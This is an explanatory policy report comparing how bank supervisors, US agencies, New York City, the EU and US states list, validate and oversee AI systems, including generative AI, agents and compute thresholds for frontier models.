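GAO also found that the National Credit Union Administration, which supervises the customer-owned lenders called credit unions, had guidance that was too narrow. It explained only how to manage models that measure interest-rate risk, which officials said had historically been the most common type. By 2025, they said, credit unions were using models for most financial decisions, including whom to lend to. The agency still noticed when one credit union was approving loans instantly without checking applicants' incomes, and sent it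 a letter about weak controls. But other credit unions had little guidance on managing such a model.

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, reviewed AI at selected banks in mid-2024. Its paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), sets out good practices, so it probably gives a favorable picture. Most of the banks kept a formal AI inventory, but a few used spreadsheets, which tend to go out of date. The reviewers found that even widely accepted definitions left "considerable ambiguity" about what counts as AI. Most banks adapted their existing definition of a model, and the model risk team often made the final decision on whether something was AI.

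Some of the banks also made the inventory part of their approval process. An entry recorded what the bank had approved a system for and in which country, and a few banks used the inventory to check that a system had passed each stage of review before it moved to the next. This gives developers a reason to list a system, because they need the entry to get it into use.

Singapore has since expanded its coverage. In November 2025 the authority proposed that all financial institutions keep an accurate, up-to-date AI inventory, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* dates the final version to October 7, 2026, with the first expectations taking effect a year later. The guidelines cover all forms of AI, including generative AI, which US agencies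 had left out of their guidance six months earlier.

### The US government's list of its own AI

US federal agencies must publish lists of their own AI uses. An executive order first required this in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later. The published lists included about 700 uses in 2023, more than 1,700 in December 2024 and more than 3,000 in the next round. As with banks, the lists grew both because agencies used more AI and because they reported it better.

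In December 2023, GAO reported that 15 of the 20 agency inventories it examined contained incomplete or inaccurate information. Two months later, it found that one of the two cybersecurity systems on the Department of Homeland Security's AI list was not AI. The department had not checked whether entries met the definition of AI. An auditor can find such mistakes by reading the entries, but reading them would not reveal a system missing from the list.

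The OCC, which had long expected banks to keep complete inventories, had not published its own AI inventory by February 2025, two months after it was due. GAO had to rely on what OCC officials told it, which it warned might be incomplete. The OCC may well have had an internal list, but its delay suggests that even an agency with long experience of inventories can treat its own as a low priority when little depends on it.

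The lists also omit some uses by design. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to itemize theirs, which presumably include some of the most dangerous.

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which created a category of "high-impact" AI. A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses presumed to be high-impact, such as deciding who is eligible for benefits. Agencies had a year to test these systems, assess their effects, arrange human oversight and give people a way to appeal. They had to stop using any system that did not meet these requirements, unless they obtained a waiver.

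That is close to consequence-based scope, and the requirement to stop is stronger than anything in the banking guidance. But the agency that wants to use a system also decides whether it is high-impact, and can override the presumption by explaining in writing why the system does not meet the definition. In the December 2024 lists, which used an earlier version of the category, agencies identified 227 uses that could affect rights or safety, about 13 percent of the total. People outside the agencies could not easily tell whether the true share was much higher.

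### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has restricted how employers use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An employer must get an independent audit of the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates of its use. The city keeps no central register, so anyone who wants a list of these tools has to look through employers' websites one at a time.

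For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, much as job applicants would. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5 percent of the employers had visibly posted an audit.

The other 373 employers may have been following the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have posted audits where the students could not find them. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the only criterion, counts for more than any other criterion, or can overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that decides its recruiters give the score no more weight than an interview does not have to publish an audit. The researchers called these cases "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

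The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible had relied mostly on complaints and received two in two years. Few applicants know when software has rejected them, so complaints are a poor measure of violations. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

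Some of the possible violations the auditors found may have had innocent explanations. Even so, the difference is too large for the department's count to be a good estimate of how many employers comply.

The weak enforcement matters more than the size of the fines. A first violation carries a $500 fine and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation, so a year could cost about $546,000. If an audit costs a hypothetical $20,000, an employer who thinks only about money should pay for it when the chance of being fined for the full year is above 3.7 percent. With two complaints in two years, many employers could reasonably have thought the chance was lower.

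### Europe and Colorado

The European Union's AI Act would create the broadest public register discussed here. Separately from its rules on general-purpose models, the Act covers "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, credit and education. Providers must enter these systems in an EU database before putting them on the market, although entries for policing and border control go in a section the public cannot see. The car-loan model would probably belong on the register if it counted as AI, because the Act names credit scoring.

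It is too early to tell whether the EU's register of high-risk AI systems works. The EU has postponed the duties for these systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

The Act lets a provider decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. The provider must still register the system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping that requirement, which would have removed the main public sign that a company had exempted a system.

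Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required companies to assess systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The legislature postponed it in 2025 and, before it took effect, replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. Even the original law would not have created a public register, so outsiders would have learned little about how many such systems there were.

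### How a system drops off the list

All of these arrangements depend to some extent on self-classification, in which the organization that uses or sells a system decides whether the rules cover it. The organization usually knows the system best, and no regulator could classify every piece of software itself. But the organization must also comply with the rules if it decides they apply, which gives it a reason to decide they don't.

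A hiring tool might give each applicant a score from 0 to 100, which a recruiter sees along with the applicant's résumé and interview notes. The employer says the recruiter makes the decision. Under New York's rules, the tool is exempt if the score counts for no more than the interview. If a federal agency used the tool, an official could argue that the score was not a principal basis for the decision, though the agency would have to explain this in writing if the use was on OMB's list. The employer and the official could both make these claims honestly, and the employer may be right about what recruiters are supposed to do, even if busy recruiters in practice interview only people who score above 80.

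The EU's exemption would be harder to use here because it does not apply to systems that profile individuals, and this one uses personal data to evaluate people.

SR 11-7, by contrast, counted a tool that turned data into an estimate as a model whether or not a person made the final decision, so a bank whose recruiter used such a tool was expected to list it. The recruiter's role would affect only how much scrutiny the tool received. The banks in Singapore's review similarly counted human involvement as one factor that could lower a system's risk rating. Under this approach, a bank that exaggerates its employees' role may check the system too lightly, but the system stays on the list, where an auditor can find it and question the rating.

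That is an advantage, because organizations often rely on human involvement without testing whether it works. In ProSight's survey, 71 percent of institutions used human review to control AI, making it by far the most common method. Yet few banks formally evaluate it, according to Risk.net.

Even under a broad definition, a bank can leave a tool off its list by claiming that it is not a model, and since 2026 it has been able to say that a tool is too simple to be one. But it is usually easier to check whether a tool produces an estimate than how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

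### What makes a list complete

The arrangements differ in what belongs on the list, who checks it, what happens if someone leaves a system off, and how people use it.

| List | What belongs on it | Who checks | Penalty for an omission | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank inventories under SR 11-7 | Any quantitative model | Internal auditors and examiners | No fixed penalty, but examiners could demand a correction | Planning validation and limiting where models may run |
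| US federal inventories | Uses of AI, with a narrower high-impact group | Mostly the agencies themselves, sometimes GAO | None | Public information and deciding which systems need safeguards |
| New York City hiring audits | Tools that outweigh other criteria | A city department, mainly after complaints | Up to $1,500 for each day | Informing applicants |
| EU high-risk register | AI in listed areas, with exemptions | National authorities, once the duties begin | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue | Public information and checks by authorities |

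New York required independent audits and its fines could add up, but its definition was easy to avoid and hardly anyone checked. Federal agencies have a reasonably broad definition but little reason to fear leaving something out. Banks had the best combination, and the most useful part of it may be that their own staff need the inventory to decide what to validate, so gaps in it cause them trouble. A public register mostly helps outsiders, who can't fill the gaps.

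Requiring AI systems to be listed before they can be used would probably help more than raising the fines. If a hospital's computer department refused to connect an AI system to patient records until it was listed, doctors who wanted to use it would make sure it was. This rule would not catch a system that needs no connection, such as a chatbot that an employee opens on a personal phone. It would also tempt people to describe their AI systems as something else, so somebody would still have to check.

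In ProSight's survey, 62 percent of respondents said their banks surveyed the whole organization every year to find new models and verify the list. But these annual surveys rely on the same people who might have failed to report a model the first time.

A second, separate search can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Suppose a bank's departments report 400 models. An auditor who has not seen their list searches the bank's software and its payments to vendors, and finds 150 models, of which 100 are among the 400. If the auditor was equally likely to find listed and unlisted models, the list contains about two-thirds of the total. The estimated total is then

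400 × 150 / 100 = 600,

so about 200 models are missing from the list, and the auditor has found only 50 of them. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

The true number would probably be higher, because a model missed by one search is often missed by the other. For example, a formula in an employee's spreadsheet involves no payment to a vendor, and the employee may not think of it as a model.

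## How bank supervisors have treated generative AI and agents

Banks have to test their models, and a system that writes text is much harder to test than a formula that estimates defaults. In April 2026 US supervisors left generative AI and agents out of their guidance on models. In November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for generative AI and agents. Supervisors in several other countries still apply the same expectations to generative AI as to other models.

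### Why language models are hard to validate

Suppose the car-lending department buys access to a large language model. The model reads an applicant's bank statements and letters from employers, then writes a one-page summary. The old formula still estimates the chance of default, but a loan officer relies on the summary to decide doubtful cases.

A generative model can summarize the same documents differently each time, because these models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an applicant earns most of her income in summer, and one summary in ten leaves this out. A validator who runs her file once has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. A 95 percent chance of catching the omission requires 29 runs, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. The bank may be able to turn off most of the randomness, but then the model might leave out the seasonal income every time, or only when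 an employer words a letter in a certain way.

Summaries also have no single right answer. A validator can count the formula's mistakes by checking which borrowers defaulted, but two good summaries of the same file may not share a sentence, so someone has to judge each one. People are slow at this and disagree, so a bank may use a second language model as a grader, which it must also validate.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error. The grader flags 90 percent of the bad summaries and, mistakenly, 5 percent of the good ones. That makes 18 bad summaries and 49 good ones, an apparent error rate of 6.7 percent when the true rate is 2 percent. A bank that knows how often its grader is wrong can correct for this:

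true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)
= (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02.

If the bank wrongly believes that the grader's false-alarm rate is 6 percent, the same formula gives 0.8 percent. That mistake of one percentage point more than halves the estimate. To measure the false-alarm rate to within a point, people would have to read about 1,800 good summaries, the kind of work the grader was supposed to save.

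The same tool can also have many uses. If a bank has tested it for writing summaries, loan officers who like it may start asking it to draft rejection letters. Lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, and a test of summaries doesn't show whether the letters give the right ones. Loan officers don't have to write code or buy anything to use the tool this way, so the validator may never hear of it. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose bots.

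Vendors may also keep a model's code, data and methods secret, as the Federal Reserve acknowledges in SR 26-2. A bank can partly make up for this with a purchased credit formula by varying the inputs, because there might be only 20 of them. This works less well with a language model, whose input can be any text. The bank may also be unable to find out whether the vendor trained the model on documents like the bank's test files, which would inflate the test results.

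The vendor can also change the model. If a validation takes ten weeks and the vendor replaces the model every thirteen, the bank has a finished validation of the version it is using for only three weeks of every thirteen. The bank can avoid this by staying on the old version until it has tested the new one, but only for as long as the vendor keeps the old one running. It can also save its test files and rerun them after every update. This takes little effort and catches known problems that return, though it may miss new ones.

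Agents are even harder to validate because they take a series of actions. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the task correctly only 82 percent of the time. A good agent corrects some of its own mistakes, which would raise this figure, but an early mistake can also mislead it at every later step. Validators therefore learn fairly little from testing the steps separately.

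The bank could still validate the tool by restricting it to summaries, checking every number in them against the original documents, and comparing the tool's omissions with those in summaries that loan officers write themselves. The last comparison is easy to forget, and it might well favor the tool. But these checks differ from backtesting a default model, and a bank that simply followed its old procedure would learn little.

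### The exclusion of April 2026

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies excluded generative and agentic AI in a footnote to SR 26-2, on the grounds that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving." The guidance still covers other forms of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores credit applications. For anything outside the guidance, the agencies left banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management.

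Ten days later, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, gave a fuller explanation in a speech published on May 1, *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (Bowman, 2026). She said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and applied it in unintended ways. She added that new technologies might need a different approach, and that she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of generative AI while encouraging innovation. These were her own views, not necessarily those of her colleagues.

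On the day of the exclusion, the OCC also announced that the agencies would ask the public for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future." No such request appears among the bulletins from late April to early June in the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), and the agencies do not seem to have issued one by the start of December.

The official reason, fast change, is a weak one for SR 26-2, which consists mostly of general principles. Fast change is a better argument against detailed technical instructions, which could be out of date within a year. The agencies even accept in SR 26-2 that validators may compare a model with others when they cannot usefully evaluate its theory, as a bank would often have to do with a language model.

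Bowman's point about the original purpose is stronger. In 2011 the agencies were concerned with methods that produce quantitative estimates, and a summary of an applicant's bank statements is not an estimate. But the exclusion depends on the technology, not its output. If the bank asked its language model for an applicant's chance of default, it would get an estimate that could decide the loan just as the formula's could, but the guidance would cover only the formula.

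### A poor fit or a gap

The case for the exclusion is that applying rules to tools they don't fit can do harm. A bank that had to put its language model through the full procedure for a default model might give up a useful tool, or it might produce a long validation report that proved very little. The second outcome could be worse, because managers would trust the tool more than they should. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece, argues that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models was slowing even careful banks, and that the OCC was right to remove a framework that did not fit.

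The exclusion also removed less oversight than it might seem to, because SR 26-2 is not binding and would not have forced banks to validate generative AI even if it had covered it. Lending and consumer laws still apply, and examiners have kept asking about AI. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI by October. They asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, used agents for cyber defense, and could control increasingly autonomous systems.

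The same opinion piece in American Banker also makes the case against, arguing that the agencies removed one framework without supplying another while companies are adopting agents faster than they are learning to govern them. It cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years but only 21 percent had a mature way to govern them. SR 11-7 gave each model a named owner and an independent validator. Responsibility for a result is harder to assign when several agents each act on the previous one's output.

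The piece relies on a finding by the company Galileo AI that a single compromised agent corrupted 87 percent of later decisions within four hours. That figure would depend heavily on how the agents were connected and whether anything checked their work, so it is not much use for predicting what would happen in a particular bank.

State attorneys general have asked Congress to bring agents under closer control, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The federal banking agencies, by contrast, had excluded agentic AI from their guidance during the previous year.

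ProSight found that many banks never validated the AI systems they kept on a separate list. This is the most worrying evidence, because the exclusion gives banks one more reason to move systems there. The agencies were probably right that the old procedure did not suit language models, but they could have kept the expectation that someone independent tests an important system before anyone relies on it, because such testing does not require the technology to be stable.

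### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4, fills part of the gap. Its title uses the term that an executive order substituted for "artificial intelligence" in official use. The term does not imply that a system is smarter than people, and even a very simple payment program can qualify. The framework covers all the AI a bank uses in its ordinary business, but the OCC notes that it applies more to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 covers the rest. The OCC used AI to help prepare the text, which a person reviewed and approved.

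The framework has sixteen components, which the OCC groups under six headings:

- *Purpose* concerns what the system may do.
- *Risk* concerns what happens if its output or action is wrong.
- *Control* deals with ways to prevent unauthorized or unsafe actions, including privacy and cybersecurity measures.
- *Oversight* deals with who watches the system and who answers for it.
- *Resilience* is about detecting a failure, containing it and keeping essential services going.
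- *Assurance* is about evidence that the controls still work, such as tests and audits.

A bank could make its controls stricter as the potential consequences of a failure or misuse grow. The OCC suggests classifying a use by those consequences, by how much agency people have given the system, and by how closely they oversee it. The classification need not depend on technical sophistication. Its framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank could consider, such as whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are, and what the system has permission to do.

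The OCC's simple payment agent could be riskier than a sophisticated drafting tool, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the agent pays every invoice that matches an order number, makes 10,000 payments a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. That is 10 wrong payments a day, and the bank may not recover the money. Suppose the drafting tool makes an error in 1 of every 20 memos, 50 times the agent's rate, but an employee reads each memo before anyone acts on it.

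The comparison holds only while loan officers use the tool just for drafting. If they begin pasting its memos into credit files without reading them, its errors affect applicants, and its rating should change. This is why the component on permitted use matters. As Morrison Foerster describes it, a bank may document what a system is and isn't meant to do, who may use it, and when a person must review or suspend it. People can still ignore a written limit, but at banks that keep logs, an auditor can check the logs against it.

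Under the framework, a person can be "in the loop", approving each action before it happens, or "on the loop", watching and able to step in. Approving 10,000 payments a day at 30 seconds each would take 83 hours of work, or more than ten full-time employees, so a bank would be tempted to put one person on the loop instead. If the payments were spread evenly over 24 hours and that person took ten minutes to notice a fault, about 70 payments would go out in that time. Whether that is acceptable depends on the size of the payments and whether the bank can get them back.

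The OCC also brings back some of the method that the agencies set aside in April. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that certain principles of model risk management may be useful for generative AI if the bank adapts the scope, frequency and independence of the work to systems whose output varies or that a vendor keeps updating. It also suggests that a complete inventory may support good governance, and that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Monitoring for rare events is sensible but demanding, because ruling out even fairly rare ones takes thousands of trials in which none occurs.

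According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC's framework for examiners sets no expectations for banks, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for AI. Examiners should look at how AI adds to familiar risks, such as credit losses and breaches of law, rather than treat it as a separate risk category. They should adjust their work to the size of the bank and the importance of the use.

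Most banks will probably read the framework anyway, since it indicates what examiners might ask. But an examiner who finds that nobody has tested a payment agent can do less about it than before. The new test for matters requiring attention, which took effect two days before the framework came out, depends mainly on financial harm. An untested agent that moves large sums might meet that test, but an untested assistant that gives customers wrong answers about their loans might not, unless it broke a consumer law. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop the new limits on supervisory criticism because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

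The framework also covers only banks that the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published a similar framework, with questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use (reported in Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

US supervisors therefore excluded certain technologies from one rulebook while continuing to judge AI by its consequences. Before Bowman explained the exclusion in a speech, she said supervisors need to know whether a bank will use AI for material tasks, how many employees can use it, and whether it directly affects customers, as in credit decisions. For AI oversight more widely, the April decision is evidence that one testing method does not suit every system. It is much weaker evidence that supervisors should ignore the systems the method doesn't suit,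 because the OCC later gave examiners a way to look at them.

Politics probably influenced both decisions. The OCC cites the executive order to support adopting AI, and Bowman asked in her speech whether supervisors had a suitably "pro-innovation mindset." The choice of "may" over "should" could reflect the administration's dislike of burdens on banks as much as any technical judgment about language models.

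### What other supervisors chose

Britain, Canada and India define models broadly enough to include generative AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which authorities from the major economies coordinate financial policy, has also proposed practices that cover generative AI.

| Text | Which institutions | Generative AI | Force and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded | Guidance, with no criticism for ignoring it; April 17, 2026 |
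| OCC framework (US) | Banks the OCC supervises | Main subject | Aid for examiners; November 4, 2026 |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Banks and similar firms with approval to calculate capital using their own models | Within a broad definition | Supervisory expectations; in effect since May 17, 2024 |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Federally regulated banks, insurers and other financial institutions | Included | Supervisory expectations; take effect May 1, 2027 |
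| Reserve Bank of India draft | Most lenders it regulates, and credit bureaus | Included, with extra expectations | Draft guidance; comments due July 24, 2026 |
| FSB consultation | Financial institutions generally | Included | Optional practices; comments due July 22, 2026 |

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority published SS1/23 in May 2023, when banks were only starting to try out generative AI. Its definition of a model allows for qualitative outputs, so a system that produces text can count as a model. The authority suggests that banks consider whether people can interpret and explain a model when judging how complex it is. SS1/23 covers fewer institutions than the old US guidance did, because it applies only to firms with approval to use internal models for capital. A smaller bank without that approval could use the same language model and not be covered.

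Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) took longer and covered more. It published the final Guideline E-23 in September 2025 and gave institutions until May 2027 to prepare. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods, and it applies to insurers as well as banks. OSFI faced the same fast-moving technology that the US agencies faced seven months later, and it chose general expectations scaled to risk.

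The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* is the broadest of the national texts and the most useful comparison for scope. It counts a tool as a model if its use has a material effect on business decisions, whether or not the institution calls it a model. This includes decision rules. The draft gives the example of a spreadsheet that may look like basic arithmetic but counts as a model if a lender uses it to set interest rates on loans.

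This makes a tool's consequences part of the definition of a model, whereas SR 26-2 can exclude a simple tool before anyone considers the harm it could do. Wells Fargo's mortgage tool probably falls outside the US definition, but it would be a model in India because it decided who got help with a mortgage.

The draft also addresses several difficulties with language models. A lender should make sure that similar inputs do not produce excessive or unexplained variation in outputs. If a vendor discloses too little about its model, the lender should limit its use of the model or take similar precautions. The lender should also consider how the vendor's updates might change the model's behavior, and should do its own validation whatever certificate the vendor provides. It should add every model to the inventory before using it. The DSCI (2026), an Indian industry body for data protection, adds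 that lenders would have to tell customers when AI drives a financial decision.

Parts of the draft look hard to carry out. The RBI would require rural co-operative banks, as well as large commercial ones, to secure the right for themselves and their supervisors to audit vendors' models. A rural co-operative has little chance of getting such a clause from a major AI company. A board committee would also have to give closer oversight to every purchased model regardless of its risk tier, even a tool for sorting email. Another provision would bar lenders from using any model that harms consumers. Taken literally, this would rule out every credit model, since all of them reject some people who would have repaid. But the draft does cover harm to customers, which the US definition of model risk leaves out.

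The FSB's proposal is the least demanding for institutions. In June the FSB (2026) offered a "menu" of 12 sound practices that institutions could apply, with case studies, and asked whether it had struck the right balance between AI in general and newer forms such as generative and agentic AI. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists assessing materiality, managing performance and keeping human oversight among the practices. Bowman, who defended leaving generative AI out of the US guidance, chairs the FSB committee responsible for this proposal, which includes generative AI, although neither text is binding.

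These texts do not yet show which approach works better. Canada's had not taken effect by December 2026, India's was a draft, and Britain's had applied for only two and a half years. But they show that excluding generative AI was a choice, because experienced supervisors who knew about the same technical problems decided that a broad definition of a model, with effort scaled to risk, could cover it.

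### AI that is on no bank's list

All of these texts deal mainly with AI that a bank uses, but by the autumn of 2026 some of the risks that most worried supervisors came from other people's use of AI. In April, Bowman had discussed the risk from Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds weaknesses in software and so can help a bank repair its systems or a criminal break into them. That month the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the largest banks to discuss the model.

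Anand and colleagues reported in October that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans, because the central banks feared that AI could seriously disrupt financial markets sooner than they had expected. One senior executive at a large European bank feared major damage within six months. The report relies on unnamed sources, but the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike said the same month that someone, probably in China, had used AI tools to hack South Korean banks.

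Even a perfect inventory of a bank's models would not help much against an attacker, because the attacker's model would not be on it. The OCC's framework addresses part of the problem, since a bank's resilience plans may cover outside agents that use its channels, such as a customer's AI assistant logging in to move money. A bank can limit what such an agent may do and prepare to recover from an attack, but it cannot validate someone else's model, and its examiners have no authority over most of the people who might use one.

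## How AI laws pick out models by compute, capability or developer

Bank examiners have no authority over the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Several newer laws do cover those companies, and whether the main ones apply depends partly on how much computation goes into training a model.

### Estimating training compute

A language model learns by adjusting its *parameters*, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. It does this while reading text in small pieces called *tokens*, each a word or part of one. The usual estimate of training compute is

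C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. The 6 comes from the work the computer does on each token. To predict the next token, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, this gives

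6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 63 percent of the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and about 6 percent of the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. A developer would have to train a model of this size on about 24 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold and about 238 trillion to reach the state threshold. Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below the state one.

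An outsider who does not know how a model works can get the wrong answer from the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct estimate is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Using the total number of parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and above the threshold.

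### The laws already adopted

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning those with high-impact capabilities. It presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, considering factors such as how many businesses use it, and can change the threshold without a new law.

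Developers of these models must test them, including by attacking them, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began on August 2, 2025. The Act gave the Commission power, from August 2, 2026, to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The law (State of California, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A developer that has trained or begun training such a model must publish a short report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety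 incidents within 15 days.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally. Only these larger developers face penalties, which reach $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of this and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the original version in December 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original defined a large developer by compute. The amendment used California's revenue figure instead and cut the penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law*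 (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

New York also borrowed from financial supervision by putting its new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks. Large developers must register with the office, renew every two years and pay the office's running costs, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office will publish a list of the developers, but not an inventory of their models. It also has broad power to write rules, which California did not give its agency. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

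### What Washington has proposed

The federal government has relied on agreements with companies. A June 2026 executive order asked them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order covered the models most capable in cybersecurity. Participation was voluntary, and the order gave officials no power to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

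On September 29 the White House issued another order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

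A bipartisan House proposal in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would also have required twice-yearly audits of four leading developers, but House Democrats rejected it within hours (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). In September, senators were negotiating a bill for models with the most advanced capabilities. It would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and it would have let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

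By December there were three more serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a testing regime for advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who tests the models and whether a developer needs permission before release.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers it | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
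|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish reports and report incidents; larger developers must follow a published risk framework | In force |
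| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar, plus registration and fees for larger developers | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| June executive order | The models most capable in cybersecurity | Give the government up to 30 days before release | Voluntary |
| White House accord | Companies that join | Hire outside auditors and hold board reviews | Nonbinding, with a first deadline of December 31 |
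| June House proposal | Leading frontier developers | Audits twice a year | Proposed |
| Senate negotiators' bill | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Design products to prevent catastrophes | Under negotiation in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Advanced models | Admit government evaluators and meet federal safety standards | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Get approval before release | Proposed |
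| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Undergo evaluation by independent organizations | Proposed |

Voluntary and compulsory oversight may differ less than they seem to. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach, which suggests that companies already find it hard to release a model over the government's objections. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, partly because it could limit how fast a developer's models improve. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

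### Why a simple threshold is attractive

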